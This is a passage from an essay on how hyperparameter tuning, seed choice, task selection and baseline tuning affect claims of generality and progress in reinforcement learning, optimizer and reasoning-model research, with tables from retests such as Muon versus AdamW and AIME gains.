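The largest of these studies is *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, by Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026). It compares ten algorithms for offline learning, in which an agent learns from recorded behaviour without acting in the environment during training. They range from behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, to offline RL methods that also use the recorded rewards. The researchers ran all ten on 57 datasets from continuous-control tasks, such as walking robots and mazes, and ran five of the algorithms on Atari recordings. They tried about 200 configurations for most pairs of algorithm and dataset, which took nearly a million GPU-hours.

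In 92% of these pairs, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds. Removing outlying configurations lowered the figure to 83%. A paper that runs ten seeds of one poorly chosen configuration may therefore estimate that configuration's score precisely but give a poor estimate of what the method can achieve. Among the best quarter of configurations, though, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Once developers have found a range of good configurations, further tuning matters less, and they need more seeds to tell the remaining candidates apart.

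Omi and colleagues measured each hyperparameter's importance by the strength of the rank correlation between its value and the score. Most algorithms responded mainly to one to three hyperparameters. Across 54 Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for all five algorithms. In continuous control, the most important one varied by algorithm. It was the discount on future rewards for one, the network's width for another, and the strength of a penalty for a third.

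The most important hyperparameter also changed between datasets for the same algorithm. For ACT, which plans short sequences of actions, the learning rate mattered most overall, but in some datasets, including two of a simulated humanoid, the number of planned actions it carried out before planning again mattered more. A developer who tunes only the learning rate, as is common, would miss this. These importance figures are rough because they rely on rank correlation, which detects steady rises and falls but can miss a hyperparameter whose best value is in the middle of its range.

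Omi and colleagues then tested how well settings transfer. For each of six algorithms, they took the best 10% of configurations in every training environment, pooled them, and used the median value of each numerical hyperparameter. This gave one configuration per algorithm, which they tested on environments they had left out. They repeated this five times, leaving out five different environments each time.

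| Configuration | Interquartile mean | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults of a popular software library | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Transferred medians | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Tuned separately in each environment | 0.93 | 0.27 |

In this table, a score of 0 matches random actions and 1 matches the behaviour in the recordings. The shortfall is the average distance below 1 and, unlike the interquartile mean, includes the worst failures. By either measure, the transferred settings improved on the library's defaults by half as much as full tuning did. Their improvement over random play was about 75% of full tuning's.

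These figures are the most direct estimate here of what a new user can expect without tuning. They probably do not apply unchanged to agents that learn by acting, which also have to explore. The held-out environments came from the same benchmark collections as the rest, so results might be worse on a truly unfamiliar task. Still, the experiment shows that some of the need for tuning comes from poor defaults, which developers can improve without changing the algorithm.

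Tuning from scratch took 25 to 50 configurations to get most of the available improvement in continuous control. Omi and colleagues scored each configuration by running the trained agent for 100 episodes, so a search of that size uses 2,500 to 5,000 episodes. That is easy in a simulator, but people often choose offline learning because acting in the real environment is expensive or dangerous. There, tuning could add more expense or danger than the method was supposed to avoid.

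### Tuning can overfit to the seeds

A search for good hyperparameters can also go wrong within a single environment. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, first varied the hyperparameters of the algorithms PPO, DQN and SAC in tasks that ranged from small grid worlds to simulated robots. Almost every hyperparameter mattered, and the worst value scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. Average scores changed fairly smoothly as a hyperparameter changed, which should make good values easy to find, but individual seeds varied so much that the search was still difficult.

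They then gave three automatic tuners a small budget, equal to ten full training runs, and compared the score on the seeds used for tuning with the score on fresh seeds. The table shows some results for PPO in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part arm up to a target and gets a penalty for every step. Lower numbers are better.

| Tuner | Seeds used to score each configuration | Penalty on tuning seeds | Penalty on fresh seeds |
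|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |
| Random search | 10 | 108 | 100 |

DEHB, which gives many configurations a short trial and trains the promising ones for longer, got the best scores on the tuning seeds. Its configurations did more than four times worse on fresh seeds. Random search scored slightly lower during tuning but produced a much better configuration.

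This is an extreme form of the winner's curse. In the earlier example with 20 equally good configurations, picking the luckiest inflated the published score but didn't make the agent worse. Here the tuner appears to have selected configurations that happened to work on a few seeds over ones that work on most, so the user gets a worse agent as well as a misleading score.

Tuning on more seeds did not reliably solve the problem. It helped random search but not DEHB in Acrobot, and beyond three seeds the results on fresh seeds generally got worse. Eimer and colleagues think scoring each configuration on many seeds makes the search harder. A reader therefore cannot tell from the number of tuning seeds whether a configuration is sound.

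The comparison between algorithms suffers too if developers report their own method on the seeds they tuned it on and run the baselines on new ones. Eimer and colleagues recommend that developers:

- tune on one set of seeds and report results from another;
- give every method, including the baselines, the same tuning budget;
- publish the ranges they searched, the tuner, its budget, the seeds and the final configuration;
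- state where any borrowed settings came from and how their originators tuned them.

### Counting the tuner as part of the method

An algorithm that is sensitive to its hyperparameters may still be general. Developers can design a method to need little tuning, as DreamerV3's developers tried to do, or they can automate the tuning and count the tuning software as part of the method.

Attempts to make algorithms less sensitive to hyperparameters have had mixed results. The normalization techniques that Adkins and colleagues tested did not clearly make PPO less sensitive, although some were designed to. Omi and colleagues had more success just by choosing better defaults, but these achieved only half of the gain from tuning. Making low sensitivity an explicit goal may help. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a competition for neural network training methods in which,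 under one set of rules, a single configuration has to succeed on nine training tasks. The learning rate was still consistently one of the two most important hyperparameters.

When tuning is automatic, a generality claim can cover the method and its tuner together. Suppose a developer packages PPO with a tuner that starts afresh in each new environment, always with the same search ranges and budget. The tuner may set a low learning rate in Pong and a high one in Breakout, but no person has made a separate choice for either game. The developer can make a single-configuration claim about the package, even if PPO alone supports only a tunable-method claim. This seems to me a reasonable way to classify claims, because the user gets exactly what the developer tested.

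Eimer and colleagues provide the best evidence that such a package could work. They tuned PPO on three simulated robots and an algorithm called IDAAC on three ProcGen games, then scored the results on ten seeds not used in tuning. With the equivalent of 64 training runs, the automated tuner DEHB ranked ahead of the published hand-tuned settings on both benchmarks. It was also slightly ahead with 16. Tuning IDAAC by hand had taken 810 runs, so automated tuning needed fewer runs and was also easier to describe.

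The claim still has to include the tuning. If an agent learns a game from two hours of play, but only after a search that uses 16 full runs, the whole process needs 32 hours of play. That could still be a good result, but it should not be compared with the result of an agent that needed two hours and no search. Eimer and colleagues similarly warn, in a blog post titled *Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning is Easy, Actually*, that badly reported tuning can heavily skew later comparisons.

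Results also depend on the tuner. PB2, which adjusts settings while several agents train in parallel, did about five times worse on fresh seeds than on its tuning seeds in one ProcGen game. DEHB did well on the robots and ProcGen but badly in Acrobot, where its budget was smaller. A claim that PPO works "with automatic tuning" can therefore be checked only if it specifies the tuner and the budget.

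People still choose the ranges that the tuner searches, and Cooper and colleagues showed that this choice can decide which method looks better. A developer who widens the range after a failure in one environment is again tuning per environment. Adkins and colleagues call a tuner's own settings "hyper-hyperparameters" and suggest measuring the sensitivity of the algorithm and tuner together, just as one would for an algorithm alone. If the combination showed low sensitivity, it would have a good claim to generality wherever users can do the trial runs.

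## Environment experiments: how far results depend on the choice of tasks

Both manual and automated tuning fit an algorithm to environments that somebody has already chosen. Researchers can measure how much that choice matters by keeping the algorithms fixed and changing the environments. If the algorithms' ranking changes, a claim that one is generally better may hold only for the tasks its developers used.

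### One hopping robot, two versions

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has two widely used versions, one in OpenAI's Gym and one in the DeepMind Control Suite. Both use the same physics simulator and require the robot to hop forward without falling over. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested whether algorithms that do well on one version also do well on the other. They trained new agents on each version, so they were testing the algorithms, not whether a trained network could transfer from one version to the other.

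Three of the algorithms learn from reward. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of the environment. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC. On the DeepMind version, SAC performed poorly, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward at all. A reader would therefore favor learning with a model after seeing only the Gym results, but not after seeing only the DeepMind results.

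The DeepMind robot has an extra joint and a different reward from the Gym robot. The Gym version also ends an episode when the robot falls, while the DeepMind version continues to 1,000 steps, with no reward while the robot is on the ground. To test whether this rule explained the results, Voelcker and colleagues removed it from the Gym version. MBPO then performed poorly, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so the rule does not fully explain the results.

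The rule mattered more for the fourth algorithm, DIAYN, which learns, without any reward, behaviours that a second network can tell apart. Its developers had reported that it learned a variety of dynamic skills on the Gym version. On the DeepMind version, it learned to hold different static poses, which are easy to tell apart and require no hopping.

The developers of all four algorithms originally used the Gym version, so their designs may suit it better. Another algorithm that learns with a model, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind version, so the experiment doesn't show that this kind of learning fails there. The two robots also have different joints and rewards, so one could consider the two versions different tasks. Voelcker and colleagues grant that the difference might not surprise anyone, but argue that an algorithm meant for all kinds of tasks should cope with a change this small.

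Changing the robot's body can reverse a whole ranking. Henderson and colleagues ran DDPG, TRPO, PPO and ACKTR (a relative of TRPO) on four simulated bodies, with these average scores:

| Body | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 3,043 | 1,255 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,715 | 2,965 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 2,926 | 3,072 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 107 | 214 |

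The order on HalfCheetah is the reverse of the order on the other three. With five seeds per score, many neighbouring results are too close to separate, but the 95% intervals for DDPG and TRPO do not overlap on any body. Averaging the raw scores does not settle which algorithm is best. TRPO wins on three of the four bodies but has the lowest average, because the gaps on HalfCheetah are so large.

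### How often another subset has another winner

Recalculating a benchmark's rankings for different subsets of its tasks gives a better idea of how common reversals are than a few striking examples do. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) did this for several benchmarks, including SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks on which it compared about 55 models. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different combinations of models in first, second and third place.

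These counts probably exaggerate how much rankings depend on the choice of tasks. Many of the 55 models were variants of the same design, so tiny differences could reorder them, and one of the six winners may have led on most of the subsets. But rankings also varied by task in a comparison of only 11 models on Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long inputs. The model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list.

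A model can have the best average score without winning any single task. Dehghani and colleagues object that averaging favours such all-rounders over specialists that may be more useful in practice. But a reader assessing a generality claim is arguably looking for an all-rounder, so the average is not always at fault when it ranks models differently from the single tasks.

For reinforcement learning, they used published results for seven algorithms that learn from recorded play of 46 Atari games. They compared the ranking on each game with the ranking by median score over all the games, using Kendall's rank correlation:

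$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average was about 0.49. If there are no ties, this means a single game reverses about one in four comparisons between two algorithms.

Omi and colleagues measured how quickly the problem shrinks as the benchmark grows. They drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets and counted how often the overall winner lost first place to the same rival on both of their summary measures:

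| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 15 | 21% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 25 | about 10% |

Poor settings probably don't explain this, because the researchers tuned every algorithm separately on every dataset. Even so, a researcher who picked 12 datasets at random would have had almost a one in four chance of naming a different winner. The study that introduced Decision Transformer, one of the algorithms, used 12 datasets in its continuous-control tests.

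Searching for a favourable subset of tasks can change the results much more than choosing one at random. Among 8,000 random subsets, Omi and colleagues found a subset of 10 datasets that put Decision Transformer clearly first, and two subsets of 12 datasets that each put a different algorithm clearly first. A reader who sees only the final list of tasks cannot tell whether it was chosen at random or found by searching.

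Results depend on the kind of task as well as the number of tasks. When Omi and colleagues grouped the datasets by who or what had produced the recordings, such as people, trained agents or scripted controllers, different algorithms led in different groups. The average rank correlation of the algorithms between groups was about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. These figures are rough because most of the groups had only four to eight datasets, but they suggest that 20 more recordings from trained agents would be weak evidence of how the algorithms learn from people.

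*Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) describes the environment as a random draw, like the seed. If researchers choose a subset of environments after seeing the results, they bias the sample towards those where their algorithm did well.

Patterson and colleagues compared two kinds of exploration noise for DDPG on 28 control tasks. Smoothly drifting noise had no overall advantage over independent noise, but it did better in 10 of the tasks, with a large gain in one where a two-legged walker has to run. Testing on only five of those ten tasks would have misleadingly shown an improvement. None of the five algorithms the researchers tested did well under their procedure, and they conclude that RL does not yet have generally applicable algorithms.

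### Development games and test games

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which made Atari a standard benchmark, anticipated some of these problems. It says that a test of generality needs tasks that are varied, resemble problems people might face in practice, and come from an independent party. Companies made the Atari games to entertain people, so no researcher could have designed them to suit an algorithm.

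Bellemare and colleagues tuned their agents on five games: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. To choose the test games, they took Wikipedia's list of 381 Atari games and kept the 123 that had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in their software, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They drew 50 at random. They said researchers would ideally run the test games only once and change nothing afterwards.

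This procedure revealed a weakness in DISCO, one of the paper's own methods, which tries to detect and classify the objects on the screen. DISCO did reasonably well on the five development games but much worse on the test games. Over all 55 games, it scored significantly below the paper's most successful method on 48 and above it on only five.

As Castro noted, many later researchers dropped this split. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that some even tuned their agents separately for each game, and recommends returning to the split.

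Patterson and colleagues got unstable rankings when they tuned on two of their six small environments. With three environments and 100 runs per configuration, they could distinguish DQN from DeepQ, but not their two simpler algorithms from each other. Using four environments did not separate that pair either, and the extra runs used up the computing time that tuning on a subset was supposed to save. They therefore advise against tuning on a subset for now.

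Tuning on the whole set of games gives a stable result, but one that applies only to that set. The split that Bellemare and colleagues proposed tests performance on games that the developer did not tune on. This is a more direct test of a generality claim, but the result depends heavily on which games are used for tuning and which for testing. Repeating the experiment with several splits, as Omi and colleagues did when they tested transferred settings, reduces that dependence but takes more computation.

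### Memorized moves

Separating the games does not help against an agent that memorizes each game as it trains. The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so in the standard software the same joystick moves always produced the same result. To exploit this, some of the same researchers wrote a program called the Brute, which stores the sequences of moves it has tried and repeats the best one, occasionally making a random move to look for something better. In an early test, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

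Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every time step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorized sequence soon goes wrong, while an agent that watches the screen can adjust. They compared the Brute with DQN:

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
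| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute appeared to be about twice as good as DQN at Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it kept only 4% of its score in Asterix and 10% in Space Invaders, while DQN lost little or nothing.

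Machado and colleagues considered simpler remedies. One is to start each game after a random pause, but the rest of the game stays predictable, and programs like the Brute still do well. Another is to replace some actions with random ones, which disrupts memorized sequences but can also hurt a program that is playing well. In Q\*bert, for example, one wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid.

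### Memorized levels

An agent can also watch the screen, adjust to disturbances and still have memorized its training levels. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in computer-generated mazes, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator. The highest possible reward was 2.1. These are the averages for the best three agents of each type on the easiest mazes:

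| Training mazes | Reward in training (both types) | New mazes, convolutional network | New mazes, fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

All the agents had perfect training scores, but on new mazes some lost points and others played almost perfectly. The design of the network also mattered. Convolutional networks suit a task like this one, where an object is worth the same wherever it lies.

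To find out how much the agents could memorize, the researchers randomly assigned each object in each training maze to be good or bad, so no rule could predict an object's value in a new maze. Agents trained on 1,000 of these mazes still earned about 2.0 in training, which they could do only by memorizing the mazes.

When Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions or random starting positions to the training mazes, the overfitted agents still scored high. A repeated action moves the agent only slightly off course, and the network can use its new position to correct the mistake. Unlike the Brute, which had memorized sequences of moves, these agents had memorized the mazes, and their overfitting showed only when they were tested on new ones.

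Memorizing levels barely weakens a single-configuration claim about Atari, because the network still gets the score. But someone who trains an agent for new situations, such as driving on unfamiliar streets, needs to know how it scores on levels it did not train on.

### Generated and curated worlds

A maze generator can supply any number of new tests, and researchers have recently extended the idea to more varied environments. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes software that generates and checks tasks for language-model agents from a stated target distribution, so nobody has to hand-write a grader for each one. *AutoEnv* (2025) reports tests of seven language models in 36 generated environments, where average scores ranged from 12% for GPT-4o-mini to 49% for o3.

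Generated tests can also mislead. Some AutoEnv environments had displays that suggested the opposite of their rules, and models scored higher in these than in the ordinary ones. But when AutoEnv reversed only the display in ordinary environments, performance fell by 69%. The misleading displays did make tasks harder, but the generator had probably made those environments simpler in other ways, so comparing only the two groups of scores would have led to the wrong conclusion.

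People who build environments by hand can change the results too. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from real records and gave three language-model agents eight tasks based on events there. In one condition, the agent could see every file the employee doing the job could see, often hundreds. In the other, it saw only the files an expert had selected for the task, typically nine.

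The agents met 68.0% of the grading criteria with all the files and 76.7% with only the files experts had selected. When they found the evidence they needed, they did about equally well in both conditions, so the selection helped mainly by reducing the need to search. Grok 4.6 gained about twice as much from the selection as the other two agents. This narrowed its gap with the leader, Claude Opus 5, from 14.2 points to 7.7, but the overall ranking stayed the same.

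Replacing one expert's selection of materials with the other's changed the score on a task by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. The experiment covered eight tasks in one company, so it cannot show how large this effect is elsewhere. Hua and Lian recommend that benchmark developers report how they selected the materials and, if possible, retest with a different person's selection.

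Other researchers have tried to choose tasks more systematically. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, select test cases that are solvable, diverse and difficult for agents in general, rather than cases that target one agent's weaknesses. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a way to shorten an expensive benchmark by choosing a subset on which agents' scores are distributed much as they are on the full set. The subset is then representative of the full benchmark, but this method cannot make the benchmark representative of tasks outside it.

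*V-ICAL Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can learn from video, lists all 126 environments that its developers considered and marks the 37 they kept. For instance, they kept the Atari games Alien and Assault but rejected Adventure and Atlantis. Readers can use the list to test agents on the rejected environments.

### General across which tasks?

One objection to these safeguards is that no set of environments is neutral. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, which its developers presented as a test of general language understanding. Seven of its eight tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which favours some network designs over others. A different but equally reasonable set of tasks might have favoured other designs.

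The objection has a simple mathematical form. Let $g(A,e)$ be the normalized score of algorithm $A$ in environment $e$, and let $Q(e)$ be that environment's share of the population of tasks that someone cares about. The algorithm's overall score is then

$$G_Q(A)=\sum_e Q(e)\,g(A,e).$$

If $A$ beats $B$ in one environment and loses in another, which one ranks higher overall depends on the choice of $Q$. TRPO and DDPG each beat the other on at least one of the four simulated bodies. Unless one algorithm does at least as well as the other in every environment, "more general" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies $Q$.

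A generality claim should state which population of tasks it covers, but that population doesn't have to be neutral. Bellemare and colleagues randomly chose their 50 test games from 123 eligible Atari games. If an agent beat a baseline in 40 of those 50, ordinary sampling theory would give a 95% interval of about 71% to 89% for its share of wins among all 123. The result wouldn't support an estimate for games on another console, and a critic could accept the Atari estimate while still thinking Atari unimportant.

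Even with random sampling, a few successes prove little. If an agent succeeds in all of five environments drawn independently from a large population, it could still fail in up to 45% of that population, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 50 successes out of 50, that limit falls to 6%. Developers rarely draw environments this way, and tasks from one family tend to resemble each other, so success in 50 Atari games is weaker evidence about tasks in general than success in 50 unrelated tasks would be.

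It is easier to define a population of tasks than to sample from it. VTAB, an image benchmark, defines its score as expected performance over a distribution that includes tasks a person can solve by sight alone. No list of such tasks exists, so the developers chose 19. When Dehghani and colleagues compared 32 models on VTAB, the best model depended on which of the benchmark's three task categories they used. Readers can learn from the definition what the score is meant to measure, but not how well the 19 tasks represent the distribution. Whiteson and colleagues' method avoids this problem by drawing environments from a known distribution, but it works only where someone can write a generator. Generators can also have hidden biases, as AutoEnv's misleading comparison shows.

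A developer who hasn't stated a population of tasks can still truthfully call an algorithm general in the sense that it has learned many different tasks, such as 49 Atari games. Using those past results to predict performance on a new task requires an assumption about how the new task resembles the old ones, and the two Hoppers show that apparent resemblance is unreliable. Voelcker and colleagues therefore want researchers to describe environments by measurable properties, such as how hard it is to discover rewarding behaviour, instead of by labels like "legged robot". A user could then check whether a new task falls within the range the developers tested. In 2024, they knew of no work that had described most of the established RL benchmarks this way.

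## Retests with equal tuning and with new questions

The experiments on tuning and environments varied one choice at a time to test how much each could matter. A retest starts with a reported gain and measures the fraction that remains under stricter conditions, called the surviving share.

Researchers can tune the older method as carefully as the new one, which removes any advantage that came from a weak baseline. They can also write new test questions to remove any advantage gained by fitting the method to the old ones.

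A surviving share is the fraction of a gain, rather than of a score, that remains on a retest. If two models score 80% and 75% on an old test and 70% and 65% on a new one, both scores have fallen by ten points, but the gap between them is still five points, so the surviving share is 100%.

### Optimizers that promised to double training speed

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. AdamW, a version of Adam, is the standard optimizer for pretraining. Developers of rival optimizers have often claimed to reach the same loss, or prediction error, 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In practice these are generality claims, because companies would use the optimizers on models far larger than the ones in their papers.

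In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) reran methods from years of research on judging how similar two images are. Papers had reported large gains, but under equal conditions the progress was marginal.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimizers. They found that many papers had copied their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A developer who used the recipe as a baseline could therefore have reported that a new optimizer was twice as fast as AdamW when it was no better than properly tuned AdamW.

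Giving both optimizers the same settings does not make the comparison fair either. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, worked best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately:

1. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until nothing helped.
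2. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of data, to find out which hyperparameters needed new values as training grew.
3. They fitted a formula to those values and used it to set the hyperparameters for models with 1.2 billion parameters.
4. They calculated how much data AdamW would have needed to match each rival's final loss. If AdamW needed 30% more, the rival's speedup was 1.3×.

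No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon's developers had claimed a 2× speedup, but the retest found about 1.3× on the smallest models and 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. Measured as extra speed, that is 30% of the claimed gain at the small size and 10% at the large one. Measured as data saved, the share for the small models is higher. A 2× speedup saves 50% of the data and a 1.3× speedup saves 23%, which is 46% of the claimed saving.

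Soap did better, keeping a speedup of about 1.3× on small models, or 75% of the gain implied by its developers' claim of 1.4×. They were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately for their comparison. Soap's speedup also fell to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters, but its developers had tested only up to 600 million, so the drop casts more doubt on extrapolating their result than on the original measurement.

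Tuning the baseline does not always make a comparison fair. The developers of Sophia, another alternative to AdamW, had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

### A retest can be badly tuned too

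In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues dispute that the speedup shrinks as models grow. They adjusted the learning rate according to the shape of each weight matrix and reduced weight decay in proportion to the network's width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The speedup quickly vanished when the scaling rules were wrong.

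Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls very slowly as computing power grows. If loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation, then

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C}\approx-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}.$$

Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of $\alpha$ as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% difference in loss looks like a 40% difference in computation, so slightly poor settings for either optimizer can create or erase a 1.4× speedup.

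Wen and colleagues ran a full search to check their formula at 1.2 billion parameters, but they describe it only for AdamW, so Muon's settings at that size may have been worse. This is not a full explanation, because the two studies also differ in other ways. Together, their results give a range of 10% to 40% for Muon's surviving share in models of about a billion parameters.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, partly reconciles the two results. They again found a speedup of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but it rose to 20–30% when they replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the size of each weight matrix constant. Because this is a new method, the result does not vindicate the original claim, but it suggests that the decline came partly from how people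 applied weight decay. The new method also beat AdamW on a model with 8 billion parameters, but the researchers chose the settings for both optimizers by hand, so that comparison lacks the equal tuning of the first study.

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured a surviving share directly for a proposed change to Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. Xin first compared the new schedule with constant weight decay at one shared setting, then tuned each version. The loss is in bits per byte of text:

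| Active parameters | Gain at shared setting | Gain after tuning both | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.035 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.031 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.024 | 0.0051 | 21% |

At the smallest size, the shared setting made the product of learning rate and weight decay about four times too high for the new schedule and five times too high for constant decay. This worsened both versions' results, but constant decay's more. In a more thorough search, 7% of the gain remained. That gain is small but probably real, because the new schedule did better with all four seeds in that search.

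The share rises with model size here, whereas it fell in the first study by Wen and colleagues. Part of the rise comes from a smaller denominator, the gain at the shared setting. That setting suited larger models better, so there was less false gain to remove. If the gain at the shared setting had stayed at 0.035, the last share would be 15%. The trend is tentative because Xin trained the two larger sizes with one seed per setting and all the models were tiny.

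All these shares measure progress per token, but a user may care about training time instead. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW led on language models when the researchers measured training time, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of it. Wen and colleagues counted tokens partly because a good implementation can keep that overhead below 10%. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested diffusion models of up to 15 billion parameters and found that Muon made more progress per step at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

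Muon also seems to depend more on tuning than AdamW does. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* found that, with one configuration picked at random for each optimizer, Muon fell short of the best result by 13.7% on average and AdamW by 7.5%. Muon's advantage can also reverse after pretraining. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that once models had trained on enough data, those trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use).

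### Reasoning gains on thirty questions

In early 2025, many groups used RL to improve the mathematical reasoning of small open models, rewarding them for correct answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested the resulting models under the same conditions.

One popular test was AIME'24, the 2024 edition of a US mathematics competition. It has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the random seed affects only the randomness in the model's answers, but scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Running the same test on another computer cluster changed one model's score by up to 8 points. With this much noise, the winner's curse could account for a large reported gain.

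Hochlehnert and colleagues tested every model on the same hardware and software, ran ten seeds on the small tests, and gave each model suitable settings and a long enough output limit to finish its answers. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests. In the retest, the three Open-RS models beat their starting model on AIME'24 by 0.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points, about a tenth of the reported gain. None of these improvements was statistically significant.

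Other models kept more. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested them on AIME'25, the next year's questions. The differences between their scores and those of the starting models show how well each gain carried over:

| Model | Further training | Gain on AIME'24 (points) | Gain on AIME'25 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | RL | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL | RL | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Open Reasoner Zero, 7B | RL | 16.4 | 15.7 |
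| Oat-Zero, 7B | RL | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| LIMR | RL | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| s1.1 | Worked solutions | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| OpenThinker | Worked solutions | 18.2 | 18.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that RL tends to overfit, and that training on worked solutions from a stronger model generalizes better. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero used RL and kept almost all of their gains. The problem seems to lie in particular recipes or starting models. AIME'25 was also harder, which could reduce a gain without any overfitting, and two sets of 30 questions are a small sample.

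The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Oat-Zero scored 79.4%, 15 points higher than the raw model it started from, which scored 64.3%. But the raw model's developers had already released a version trained to follow instructions, and it scored 82.9%, 3.5 points higher than Oat-Zero.

### Random rewards that seemed to teach mathematics

LIMR and the larger Oat-Zero model both started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues (2025) used the same model in *Spurious Rewards* to test whether the rewards in this kind of training need to be correct. The usual claim is that training improves a model by reinforcing the reasoning that led to right answers. They replaced the correct rewards with random ones.

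According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of this research, random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Only the 7.7-point difference, or 26% of the gain from correct rewards, can be credited to information about which answers were right. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little with random rewards or got worse. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on the AIME 2025 questions.

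The retest does not show how the other 74% arose. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a limit on training updates that PPO made popular. Clipping can strengthen tendencies a model already has, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a useful tendency to reason in computer code.

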